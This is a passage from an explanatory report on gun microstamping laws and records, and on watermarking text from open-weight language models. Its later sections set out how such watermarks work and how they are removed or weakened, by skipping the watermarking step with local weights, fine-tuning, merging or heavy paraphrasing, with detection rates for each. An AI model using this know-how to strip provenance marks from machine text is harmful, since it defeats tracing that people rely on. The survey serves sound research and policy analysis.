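New Jersey's seven criteria for approving a gun don't cover whether the owner could remove the mark. The UC Davis researchers found that ordinary household tools easily destroyed the characters once the firing pin was out of the gun, but thought this would be difficult with the pin in place. NIST added that a gun still works normally after the characters are destroyed, and that an owner could instead replace the pin with an unmarked one. Some owners would do this innocently during routine maintenance.

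This weakness is worse than the corresponding one in a reference database. A pistol's incidental marks come from several surfaces, so changing one surface leaves the marks from the others. A microstamp on the firing pin is confined to one small, removable part. The gear code doesn't reduce this weakness, because it is on the same tip as the characters it is meant to back up.

Examiners can still use older methods on a cartridge case if the code has been removed. The Massachusetts legislature's *Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology Final Report* (2025) notes that they could fall back on the incidental marks if someone had tampered with the pin. The commission's 13 members included Lizotte, who disclosed a financial interest. The incidental marks would still let examiners link two shootings, or match a case to a pistol that police had recovered. Examiners could not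 use the case alone to identify a gun they had never seen, which is the one thing microstamping adds.

Engineers could make removal harder. In UC Davis' *Study on Microstamping of Guns*, Howitt suggested making the impression with an extremely hard ceramic, which would be very difficult to file, instead of the relatively soft firing pin. Engineers could also engrave the breech face, which costs an owner more to replace than a firing pin. But a mark there may have to transfer to brass as well as to the primer, and the rimfire results suggest that it transfers poorly to brass. NIST saw no realistic mechanical solution at present.

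How much removal matters depends on how many offenders would do it, which can't be determined from the tests. Serial numbers are a rough comparison. People know guns have them and can file them off, yet serial-number problems of every kind, including simple errors, stop only a small share of ATF's traces. The true share of defaced guns could be higher if police don't submit guns whose numbers they can't read. Offenders might also have more reason to remove a microstamp, because its code can be left on a cartridge case at the scene even when they take the gun away. A mandate would probably catch impulsive shooters more often than careful ones, because the codes would probably be missing most often from planned shootings.

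## What happened when states tried to require microstamping?

California's legislature first required microstamping in 2007. A patent condition delayed the rule for more than three years, and once it took effect, gun makers stopped offering new designs in the state. By 2023, they had not put any microstamped models on sale there. That year, California passed a new law that depends less on gun makers' cooperation.

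### California's first law

In 1999, California made it a crime, with some exceptions, to sell a handgun that fails the state's safety tests. Since 2001 it has kept a roster of the models that pass. A 2007 law, AB 1471, added microstamping to the requirements for any semiautomatic pistol not already on the roster (California Senate Committee on Public Safety, 2023). The pistol had to stamp its make, model and serial number on each cartridge case from at least two places in its mechanism. Models already on the roster could stay on sale without the feature.

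California legislators set the requirement to take effect on 1 January 2010, provided that the state's Department of Justice certified that more than one maker could use the technology free of patent restrictions. Without that condition, the law might have given one company control over every new pistol sold in the state. The inventors, Lizotte and Ohar, had obtained a series of patents in the mid-2000s, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General. The department issued its certificate on 17 May 2013.

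Gun makers then introduced no microstamped models. They said they could not mark a cartridge case from two places inside the gun. Refusing cost them fairly little, because each maker could keep selling its older models and lost only the chance to sell newer ones, which its rivals were not selling either.

NSSF, the gun makers' trade association, sued the state in 2014. It argued that nobody could comply, citing a maxim in California's Civil Code, "The law never requires impossibilities". The state supreme court rejected the argument in June 2018, in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. State of California*. It held that courts can use the maxim to interpret a statute, and can sometimes excuse a person for whom compliance is impossible, but can't strike down a statute because complying with it is impossible. The court did not decide whether two-place microstamping was possible.

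The makers' side lost in federal court the same year. In *Pena v. Lindley*, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, upheld the requirement as a reasonable response to untraceable bullets at crime scenes.

In 2020 the legislature addressed the makers' main complaint by requiring pistols to mark the case from only one place instead of two, starting in July 2022. No microstamped model had appeared by April 2023. This suggests the two-place rule was not the makers' only reason for refusing, though nine months is not long to bring a new pistol to market. The 2020 law also gave them a new reason to hold back, because the state would remove three older pistols from the roster for each new one it added.

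### How the makers' refusal helped them in court

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court changed the test for gun laws in *New York State Rifle and Pistol Association v. Bruen*. Showing that a law serves an important public purpose is no longer enough, and a government must now show that the law is consistent with the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation.

Two federal judges in California applied the new test in March 2023, and both blocked the microstamping requirement. On 20 March, Judge Cormac Carney blocked it and two others, which required a device that shows whether a round is in the chamber and one that stops the pistol firing when the magazine is out. Carney found that no pistol on the market anywhere combined the three features, and that microstamping on a broad scale was neither feasible nor commercially practical. On 31 March, Judge Dana Sabraw blocked the same three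 requirements and the rule that removed older pistols from the roster.

Gun makers said they could not comply with the law, but the state supreme court refused to strike it down on that ground. Five years later, a federal judge blocked it, partly because no pistol complied. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety warned that the next law would also remain open to constitutional challenge for as long as makers declined to sell microstamped pistols.

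### The 2023 law, step by step

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 452 on 26 September 2023. It deleted microstamping from the roster law, along with the provision that the two judges had blocked, and created a separate rule for dealers. That rule takes effect only if the California Department of Justice finds first that microstamping works and then that people can buy it. This sequence of events comes from the department and the text of the statute on FindLaw.

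| Step | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate whether microstamping is viable | Begin by 1 March 2025 | Department found it viable on 18 July 2025 |
| Set performance standards | 1 September 2025 | Standards are in the state's regulations |
| Start taking licence applications from makers of components | 1 January 2026 | Department has published a testing procedure |
| Give grants or contracts to licensed makers | 1 July 2026 | No announcement by early August |
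| Rule on commercial availability | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due |
| Dealers sell only microstamping-enabled pistols | 1 January 2028 | Depends on both findings |

The standards must require component makers to show that a representative sample produces legible marks "with reasonable reliability, including after repeated firing". Licence applicants send samples to a state-certified laboratory, which tests them in a pistol and reports to the department. Makers that hold a federal firearms licence don't need the state one.

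The department must determine whether licensed makers are selling components at commercially reasonable prices and whether microstamping-enabled pistols are readily available in California. Either finding is enough for it to rule that microstamping is available. The sales rule would then apply to semiautomatic pistols made, or delivered to a dealer, on or after 1 January 2028.

The 2007 law depended on manufacturers redesigning their pistols. SB 452 also lets a dealer or gunsmith fit a qualifying firing pin and certify the gun, so a manufacturer can no longer block microstamping by doing nothing. Somebody still has to produce the pins, and the grants were supposed to help with that.

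In August, Edwards (2026) noted on a gun-rights site that the deadline for grants had passed without an announcement (*California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*). Edwards and the gun-rights lawyer Matt Cubeiro infer that the state probably made no grants, because Attorney General Rob Bonta regularly publicises gun-control measures. That inference seems reasonable, though the lack of an announcement is weak evidence. Edwards doubts that a missed deadline would cancel the law, since the statute sets no penalty for missing it and does not say that the 2028 date would move.

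A lack of grants would still matter in 2027. Without licensed makers selling pins at a reasonable price, the department could reach a positive ruling only if microstamped pistols were already on sale, and the industry has declined to supply those since 2013. The sales rule could therefore fail to take effect even if no court blocks it. A negative ruling may not be final, because the statute requires the department to update its determination every year, although that duty arguably begins only after a positive ruling.

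### New Jersey and New York

New Jersey's 2022 law puts much less pressure on buyers. A state examiner decides which models qualify for a roster of microstamping-enabled guns. Once the roster includes a model and the attorney general certifies that such guns are commercially available, every dealer must offer at least one. Customers can still buy a pistol without microstamping, but they get a rebate of 10% of the price, up to $30, if they choose one on the roster.

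Only a maker, its authorised distributor or dealer, or someone with their consent may submit a gun for the roster, so the roster would stay empty if the whole industry refused. But one willing maker would be enough to trigger the duty on every dealer. The submission process was only about to open when New Jersey certified the technology as viable in February 2024.

New York also passed its law in 2022, with a start date in 2024. California's legislators largely copied it in their first draft of SB 452, including its ban on dealers selling unmarked semiautomatic pistols and its requirement that the state designate a body to help service the guns. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety could not tell what that body would do, since private businesses would also fit the parts. New York and California aim to limit what people can buy, while New Jersey tries only to make sure that dealers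 stock a marked gun.

### Who supports a mandate, and who opposes it?

Makers argue that microstamping costs too much, works inconsistently and is easy to remove. The tests partly support them on the last two points. SB 452 addresses cost by delaying its requirement until parts or pistols are available. The April 2023 draft made it a misdemeanor to disable a microstamp on purpose, with up to six months in jail for a first offence. Owners could still replace a damaged part with another valid one, or change it for a legitimate sporting purpose. The penalty might deter an ordinary owner but would do little to deter someone planning a shooting.

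Gun owners' groups see the mandate as a disguised ban on new pistols. In the decade after 2013, the effect on new designs was much like a ban, though manufacturers helped cause this by refusing to make pistols with microstamping.

Gun-control groups stress how many shootings go unsolved. The Brady Campaign sponsored SB 452, whose author wrote that police had solved only 40% of California's gun crimes in 2021, and 55% of the homicides. Those figures show that police need better leads, but they don't measure how often a microstamp would have supplied one. The committee conceded that the technology's real-world effectiveness was "difficult to ascertain" because the state laws requiring it had either not yet taken effect or not produced a certified gun.

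The committee also compared a microstamp to a car's licence plate. The comparison works for the mark itself, but police can look up a plate because the state keeps a register of vehicles and their owners. Federal law forbids a national register of guns and their owners.

It is harder to tell where police organisations stand. The committee's list for its April 2023 hearing has Brady as the bill's source, Everytown as a supporter and "none known" under opposition, with no police organisations on either side. Police chiefs have taken positions on related questions. In written questions to Robert Cekada, then the nominee to lead ATF, Senator Dick Durbin noted that the International Association of Chiefs of Police had called for an end to the limits on local officers' access to trace data. Cekada (2026), in *Questions for the Record from Senator Lee for Robert Cekada*, replied that ATF already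 gives full results to the agency with jurisdiction over a trace and withholds them only from third parties.

### Existing guns and home-made guns

Even a mandate that worked perfectly would miss most pistols at first, because people already own them. As worded, SB 452 may cover some second-hand pistols transferred through a dealer after 2028, but not those that stay in private hands.

The existing stock of guns matters less than its size suggests, because guns used in crime tend to be newer than guns in general. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule on how long to keep sales records, gives data on guns traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021. The median time from a gun's last known purchase to its recovery by police was 1,293 days, or about three and a half years. The share recovered within three years of purchase rose from 40% in 2017 to 53.9% in 2021.

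If every gun sold from a certain day carried a microstamp and these patterns held, between 40% and 54% of traceable crime guns would be marked after three years, and about 87% after 20 years. These are upper limits for California, because the ATF data cover the whole country and every type of gun, and a pistol bought in a state with no mandate would have no code. The data also leave out guns that ATF could not trace to a buyer, many of which are presumably older.

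A dealer mandate does not cover home-made guns, often called "ghost guns", because no dealer sells the finished weapon. In 2022, ATF began to treat some kits and nearly complete frames as firearms, so licensed dealers had to put serial numbers on them and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld at least some uses of that rule in 2025.

The courts have not settled how far the rule reaches. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Informational Bulletin on New Ghost Gun Laws* (2025) mentions a court decision that required the federal government to regulate certain partly finished receivers for AR-type rifles. But in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed what appears to be the same case, a suit over the rule by California and the gun-control group Giffords, according to Edwards's *Ninth Circuit Tosses Gun Controllers' Lawsuit Against ATF* (2026).

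California has also regulated the tools and instructions for making guns. Since January 2026 it has tightened the rules on selling gun barrels and gun-making machines, and on giving unlicensed people digital files for making guns. Another law, AB 2047, will require 3D printer manufacturers to block the printing of guns. Moms Demand Action, the campaign group behind *Leading the Way*, supported it, as did the California Police Chiefs Association. Moms Demand Action cites a seizure of 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns from an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. But Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that the main duty can't begin until the standards body ASTM International acts, that existing printers are exempt, and that the software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. Like SB 452, the printer law depends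 on a technical finding and exempts equipment people already own.

### The ban on a gun registry

A microstamp leads to a buyer only if someone has kept the records. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars new federal rules from requiring dealers' records to go to a government facility or setting up "any system of registration" of guns, owners or sales. As worded, the law doesn't by itself stop a state from keeping records under its own law.

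Microstamping would add one new record, a list linking each code to a serial number. The list would not have to name gun owners, so it would probably raise fewer privacy objections than a file of buyers. Police would still need the dealer's form to connect the serial number to a person. Those forms became the subject of a national dispute in 2026.

ATF scans the sales records it receives from dealers that have closed. By June 2025, it held about 1.3 billion images and was receiving 6.8 million records a month. In a February letter, Representative Michael Cloud (2026) of Texas and 26 other House members called this collection an "illegal, digital, searchable gun registry". Tuccille (2026), in *The ATF Created a Backdoor Gun Registry. Lawmakers Want an Explanation*, made the same argument in the libertarian magazine Reason.

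Cekada denied that ATF has an illegal registry and said the agency takes care that nobody can search the records by name. Senator Ted Cruz's question to Cekada shows why that doesn't reassure critics. Cruz said a former director had explained that ATF pays for a version of its document software with name searches removed. If that's right, staff can't look up an owner today but might be able to after a software change. The two sides disagree about whether a registry means having the information or being able to search it by person. A 2016 congressional audit found that the image system complied with the restrictions, although according to the report's title, ATF "Did Not Always Comply" with the limits on its funding.

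On 6 May 2026, ATF proposed to discard most sales records after either 20 or 30 years. From 1985 to 2022, dealers had to keep records for only 20 years, but a 2022 rule made them keep every record until they closed. ATF argues that old records have become less useful, because 89% of successful traces in the 2024 fiscal year relied on records less than 20 years old, up from 73% in 2014. But the number of successful traces that used older records fell only from 56,620 to 49,920, and their share shrank mainly because ATF completed many more traces of newer guns.

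The choice between 20 and 30 years also matters more than ATF suggests. ATF says the extra decade produced "almost 10,000 additional successful traces" in 2024. But its table lists 49,920 traces that used records over 20 years old and 29,377 that used records over 30, a difference of about 20,500. ATF seems to have counted only the records aged 25 to 30.

In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published on Everytown's site, Parsons (2026) warned that the proposal would hinder about 50,000 traces a year. That matches the number of recent traces that used records more than 20 years old, but the immediate loss would probably be smaller. Nearly all of those traces used the files of closed dealers, and the 20-year retention period for those files would start when ATF received them. If a sales form from 1990 arrived in 2015, ATF could keep it until 2035. Losses would grow later,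 as dealers still in business destroyed old forms that would otherwise have gone to ATF.

A less noticed part of ATF's proposal would let dealers discard most background check forms for private gun sales after 90 days. A private buyer and seller can ask a dealer to run a check before the sale, and investigators might be able to use the form to learn who owned the gun after its first buyer. ATF reasons that storing the forms longer would discourage people from requesting a check that isn't required. Keeping the forms would help with tracing, but it could also lead to more guns being sold without any check.

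Both gun-rights and gun-control advocates have criticized the compromise. Gun Owners of America called it a "step in the right direction" but inadequate, according to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026). The group's senior vice president had already told senators that ATF should not keep closed dealers' records at all (Pratt (2026), in *Written Testimony*). Three House Democrats, Lee, Frost and Mfume (2026), wrote that the changes appeared to follow the group's lobbying. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) opposed the rule outright, and the House Gun Violence Prevention Task Force (2026) asked ATF to withdraw the entire package of more than 30 proposals that included it.

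The rule was still a proposal in late September, and Congress was still arguing about the records in November (Knighton, 2026, *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*). If ATF settles on 20 years, a dealer who sells one of California's first mandatory microstamped pistols in January 2028 could destroy the buyer's form in January 2048. A cartridge case found after that might still have a legible code, but there might be no record of the buyer's name.

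## Can a watermark survive in a model that anyone can download and change?

A microstamp works only while the engraved firing pin stays in the gun. The usual text watermark has a similar weakness. The software that runs the model adds it while choosing each token, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can turn it off. Researchers have tried putting the mark into the model's weights instead, so that ordinary use produces marked text. They can now do this well, but the mark often fades once users change the model.

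### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known scheme. Before each token is generated, the software uses a secret key and the previous token (or several) to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, often a quarter. The software adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and then draws a token as usual.

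In the earlier example, "The suspect fled in a" could continue with "car" (67%), "van" (24%) or "taxi" (9%). If only "van" is green and the bonus is 2, the chance of "van" rises to about 71% and that of "car" falls to 26%. If the model were almost certain of "car", the same bonus would hardly matter. Green lists therefore leave a weaker signal in computer code than in an essay, because code often allows only one next token.

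The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. In text written without the key, a share of about γ will be green by luck. If G of the T tokens are green, the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation. With γ = 0.25, a 200-token text without a watermark would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90, the surplus is 40 and z is about 6.5. Chance would produce that many green tokens in fewer than one in a billion texts. A 1% false positive rate requires a z of only about 2.33, or 65 green tokens.

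The formula treats each token as an independent draw. A text that repeats one phrase many times breaks that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated combination of tokens only once.

A watermark is harder to detect in shorter text. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the example, z is 6.5 for 200 tokens, 3.3 for 50 and 2.1 for 20. A fraudulent text message may be too short to test. Rewriting also lowers z. If somebody replaces half of the 200 tokens and the new ones are green only by chance, the green count falls to about 70 and z to 3.3. Real edits lower z further, because changing one token also changes the green list for the next.

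### SynthID and the hosted model

Google has used a different scheme, SynthID, in its Gemini models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a keyed function scores every candidate 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and a random draw settles ties. The overall winner goes into the text. The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

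The signal comes from picking the candidate with the higher score. In a round with two different tokens, at least one scores 1 three-quarters of the time, so the winner's score averages 0.75 instead of 0.5. If both candidates are the same token, the average stays at 0.5. With "car", "van" and "taxi", the two candidates match about half the time, so the winner's score averages about 0.62. Further rounds add evidence. Engineers can also set up the tournament so that, averaged over all possible keys, each token is as likely as it would have been without the watermark. When Google tried SynthID on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

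In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) tested SynthID on two open-weight models, using 200-token continuations of news stories. At a 1% false positive rate, SynthID detected 98.6% of the watermarked texts from one model and 99.4% from the other. Those rates apply only when the watermark is switched on, as the researchers had chosen to do.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains why that choice matters. The green list and the tournament both act on probabilities the model has already computed. Customers of a hosted model see only the finished text, but someone who has the weights can get the probabilities directly and draw tokens from them, skipping the watermarking step without needing to discover the key. A company that hosts an open-weight model could still use SynthID, but nobody can make the owner of a private copy do so.

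### Three ways to mark the weights

One solution is to train the model to imitate its own watermarked output. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) call this watermark distillation. The teacher is the original model with green-list software attached. The student starts as a copy of the model, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

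Loss = Σ_t KL(teacher's probabilities at position t ‖ student's probabilities at position t)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. After training, the student model favours green tokens without any special software, and the ordinary z test can detect the excess of green tokens in its text.

The student copies the teacher imperfectly, so Zhao and colleagues detected the watermark in only 76% of texts from one distilled model and 58% from the other. A larger bonus improves detection but makes the writing somewhat worse. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% detection on English text from Llama-3.1-8B, but perplexity rose from 3.8 to 5.4. Perplexity measures how poorly a second model predicts the text, and a lower score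 usually means more fluent writing.

GaussMark, by Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin (2025), needs no training. The developer picks one group of weights, adds a small random number to each and keeps those numbers as the key. To test a text, the detector works out how a slight change to each of those weights would alter the probability that the original model gives the text. This list of sensitivities is called the gradient. The random numbers made some texts likelier than before, and the marked model tends to write those texts, so the gradient tends to line up with the key:

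ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the list of random numbers, σ is their standard deviation, and g is the gradient. The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. If the text has no connection with the key, ψ follows the standard bell curve. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a 1% false positive rate no matter who wrote the text, which is an advantage over some newer methods.

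More noise makes the mark easier to detect but harms the prose. MarkTune starts with a little noise, then trains the model with ψ as a reward while penalising it for drifting from good writing. On news text, Zhao and colleagues raised detection from 79% to 96% on one model and from 71% to 98% on the other, with slightly better perplexity than GaussMark on both. Block helped develop both methods.

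Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the model's last layer, a large table of numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. They add a fixed table, ΔW, which is the product of three smaller ones:

ΔW = G × S × P

P rearranges the internal state so that passages with similar meanings are close together. S uses the result to weight each of 254 prepared green lists, and G adds the bonus for tokens on those lists. Rewording a passage should therefore leave its green lists mostly unchanged, whereas in the older scheme changing a single word gives the next token a new list.

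The OpenStamp detector runs the text through both the marked and the original model and compares the probabilities they give to each token:

LLR = (1/T) Σ_t log [p_marked(token t) / p_original(token t)]

A token adds 0.41 to the sum if the marked model gives it a 30% chance and the original gives it 20%, but subtracts 0.29 if the marked model gives it only 15%. In marked text, the additions outweigh the subtractions. Bakshi and colleagues detected at least 99% of texts from unmodified models at a 1% false positive rate. On Python code, at a false positive rate of only 0.1%, they detected 92% from one model and 84% from the other, compared with 13% and 20% for a distilled mark.

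The paper describes the loss of quality as minimal, which seems generous. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% on three of the four additional watermarked models, and by 48% on the smallest. But scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

A more serious limit of OpenStamp is that the developer has to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who could compare it with the released one would learn the mark. The method therefore can't be used on gpt-oss-120b or any other model whose unmarked weights are already public. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from running the detector, so an investigator would have to ask the developer to run it, much as ATF has to ask a gun's maker where the gun went.

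Many recent models contain sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any one token. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) train three secretly chosen experts to favour green tokens. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model and checks for a surplus of green tokens just after the points where those experts were active. Across eight models, the method detected an average of 92.5% of 300-token texts at a 1% false positive rate, while perplexity rose by 14% and accuracy on standard tests fell by 0.4 points. The paper addresses stolen weights, but a developer who releases a model deliberately also loses control of how people run it.

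All these methods put the same mark in every copy of a release. Giving each recipient a different mark is a separate problem.

### Marks in open image models

The first public release of the image model Stable Diffusion added its watermark to the finished picture in a separate step, which users could leave out. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) moved the watermark into the model. Stable Diffusion first makes a picture in compressed form, then a component called the decoder expands it into pixels. The researchers trained the decoder to hide the same 48-bit code in every picture, and a separate network reads the code.

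An unmarked picture should match each bit about half the time. If the detector requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to match, an unmarked picture will pass by chance about three times in ten million. Fernandez and colleagues reported that they could identify more than 90% of pictures after cropping away nine-tenths of each one, with a false-positive rate below one in a million.

The mark holds up less well when somebody changes the model itself. Fernandez and colleagues found that further training could weaken the mark, but that the pictures began to deteriorate. But *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a retrained model could produce unmarked pictures with much the same visual quality.

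SleeperMark, by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), is a watermark designed to survive fine-tuning. It appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, so it helps an owner who can send prompts to a suspect model, but not someone who has only a picture found online.

### How far detection falls when users change a model

Gloaguen and colleagues use "durability" to mean how well a mark survives changes to a model's weights. Most people who change the weights do so for reasons unrelated to watermarks, so a mark could disappear by accident, as a microstamp can. They quantize a model (store its weights at lower precision) so that it fits on cheaper hardware, prune it by setting less important weights to zero, fine-tune it for a particular job, or merge it with another model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted almost 200,000 such edited models when the paper appeared.

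Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, changed it and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens after each change. These are the detection rates at 5% false positives, a more lenient setting than the usual 1%:

| Change to the model | Distilled green-list mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization, five methods | 98–99% | 95–99% |
| Pruning of up to half the weights | 98–100% | 91–98% |
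| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Unmarked text would score 5% on this test, so 22% is a weak signal. Quantization and pruning do little harm to the watermark because they are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Merging dilutes the watermark because, in a simple merge, each new weight is α times the marked weight plus (1 − α) times the original weight, so any change the watermark made to a weight shrinks to a fraction α of its size.

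Fine-tuning weakens the watermark because ordinary text contains its normal share of red tokens, and training on it pulls the model's preferences back towards normal. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *PRO* by fine-tuning a watermarked model. Detection collapsed after training on unmarked text but held up after training on watermarked text. Developers can't expect users to train only on watermarked text.

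OpenStamp did better when its inventors, Bakshi and colleagues, put marked models through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests instead of just continuing a text. On news text from Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp's detection rate at 1% false positives remained 100%. On answers to instructions, it was 70%, compared with 30% for GaussMark and 9% for a distilled mark. An older scheme by Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), which gives the model a fixed preference for certain tokens, reached 71%, but it needs a component that most open models lack. On Mistral-7B, OpenStamp's detection rate for answers was only 45%.

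The 100% figure is accurate but not very informative, since few people tune a model to follow instructions and then use it to continue news articles. The 70% and 45% figures are closer to what an investigator would face. In other tests, too, the mark faded fastest in the subject that the user trained on. If somebody fine-tunes a model for a harmful task, the mark will probably be weakest in the outputs from that task.

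The first outside test of OpenStamp, *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026), is harsher. It used texts of only 64 tokens and a fixed threshold, counting a text as marked if the marked model was at least 100 times as likely as the original to have produced it.

| Change to the model | Detected, Llama-2-7B | Detected, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
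| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Pruning of 30% of the weights | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Light fine-tuning, 500 steps | 28.8% | 11.6% |

The fine-tuning left the marked last layer unchanged but shifted the rest of the model in a way that worked against the mark. On Llama-2-7B, the average evidence fell by about 0.21 per token, or 13.5 over a 64-token text. A total of 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) was enough for a match.

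These low rates somewhat exaggerate the loss. The detector still scored a text from the fine-tuned model higher than one from the unmarked original 97.5% of the time for Llama and 93% for Mistral. Much of the signal had survived, but not enough to pass a strict threshold in a short text. Longer texts or a lower threshold would probably catch some of the missed cases.

It is unclear how far anyone could safely lower the threshold, because the limit on false positives is guaranteed only for text written by the original model. For that text, the ratio of the two models' probabilities averages exactly 1, so it can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. Shekhar and colleagues found no false positives in 500 such texts per model. But an investigator will mostly be testing text by people and by other models, and Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that typical OpenStamp scores on unmarked text vary with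 its source.

te Lintelo and colleagues measured a similar problem in their own detector. When they set the threshold using only text from the unmarked version of one model, it wrongly flagged 4.7% of human writing instead of the intended 1%. They had to calibrate it on four kinds of innocent text to bring the rates back to about 1%. None of these rates allows for forgery, in which somebody plants a mark on purpose.

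### Training the mark to last

Some researchers now try to make watermarks that survive the changes users will make to a model. Merging is an obvious change to prepare for, since Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. At each step of merge-adversarial training, Scharff and colleagues temporarily blend the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions and adjust the weights so that the blend also produces marked text.

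They then fine-tuned the marked model separately on German and on mathematics and merged the two results evenly using SLERP, which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. At a 1% false positive rate, detection on German text was 70%, compared with 22% for an ordinary distilled mark. On mathematics it was 53% compared with 8%, and on English 47% compared with 35%. Across the SLERP tests, the gain averaged 25 percentage points.

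Oddly, the watermark was easier to detect in the merged model than in either of the two models it combined. On German text, the detection rate was 17% for the model tuned on German and 40% for the one tuned on mathematics. Perhaps the two rounds of tuning damaged the watermark in different ways, and averaging the weights cancelled some of the damage while keeping what the two models shared.

The figures for the parent models show that merge-adversarial training does little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning. Before any merging, fine-tuning alone had cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% in the subject the model was tuned on, and to 28–40% in other subjects. For the model tuned on mathematics, detection on mathematics was 24% with merge-adversarial training and 21% without it.

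Xue and colleagues tried to protect against fine-tuning as well. Their method, PRO, lets the green-list pattern change during training into one that is easier for the model to learn. It also simulates updates that would erase the mark and trains the model to resist them. At 5% false positives, PRO detected 99% of texts from the unmodified model and 57% after an even merge with the original, compared with 30% for plain distillation. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, PRO missed most texts. It detected 37% when the subject was mathematics and 39% when it was code, compared with 23% and 26% for plain distillation.

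Adding the watermark earlier in training may help more. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch to produce watermarked text, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, they detected 91% of its general text at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 48% for the standard method. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, the figures were 57% and 47%. Nobody knows whether this would work on a large model, and testing it would be expensive.

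The expert-based method also held up fairly well. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, te Lintelo and colleagues still detected 60% to 66% of texts at a 1% false positive rate. When they trained a different, conventional model to imitate the marked one, the new model picked up the watermark too, and they detected about 80% of its texts.

These numbers can't fairly rank the methods, because the researchers used different models, text lengths, false-positive rates and amounts of fine-tuning, and most were testing their own inventions. Across the studies, though, marks in the weights nearly always survive compression but fade with fine-tuning, sometimes within a few hundred steps. Failing to detect a mark is therefore poor evidence that the text came from another model.

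### Rewording the text

A user can also leave the model unchanged and have another model paraphrase its output. This affects hosted and open-weight models alike. After paraphrasing, Bakshi and colleagues still detected 91% of OpenStamp texts from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B at a 1% false positive rate. They detected about 60% of texts with distilled watermarks on both models, and 55% and 41% of GaussMark texts, respectively. When they removed the part of OpenStamp that groups passages by meaning, its detection rates dropped to 76% and 73%, so that part seems to help.

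Zhao and colleagues compared lighter and heavier rewording, as well as translation into French and back. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives for their two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B:

| Change to the text | MarkTune | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% and 98% | 99% and 99% |
| Lighter paraphrase | 85% and 84% | 58% and 55% |
| Translation into French and back | 86% and 83% | 82% and 61% |
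| Heavier paraphrase | 25% and 27% | 7% and 8% |

Each team found its own method the most robust to paraphrasing, and neither tested the other's. MarkTune's advantage over SynthID is large enough to take seriously, but heavy rewording defeated both most of the time. Deleting or swapping words also made MarkTune's watermark much harder to detect, though it damaged the prose. After deleting a fifth of the words, Zhao and colleagues detected about half of the MarkTune texts and more than three-quarters of the SynthID texts.

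### Is a strong watermark impossible?

Better engineering could improve all these figures, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that there is a limit. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They proved that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark can exist, even if the key and the method are both secret.

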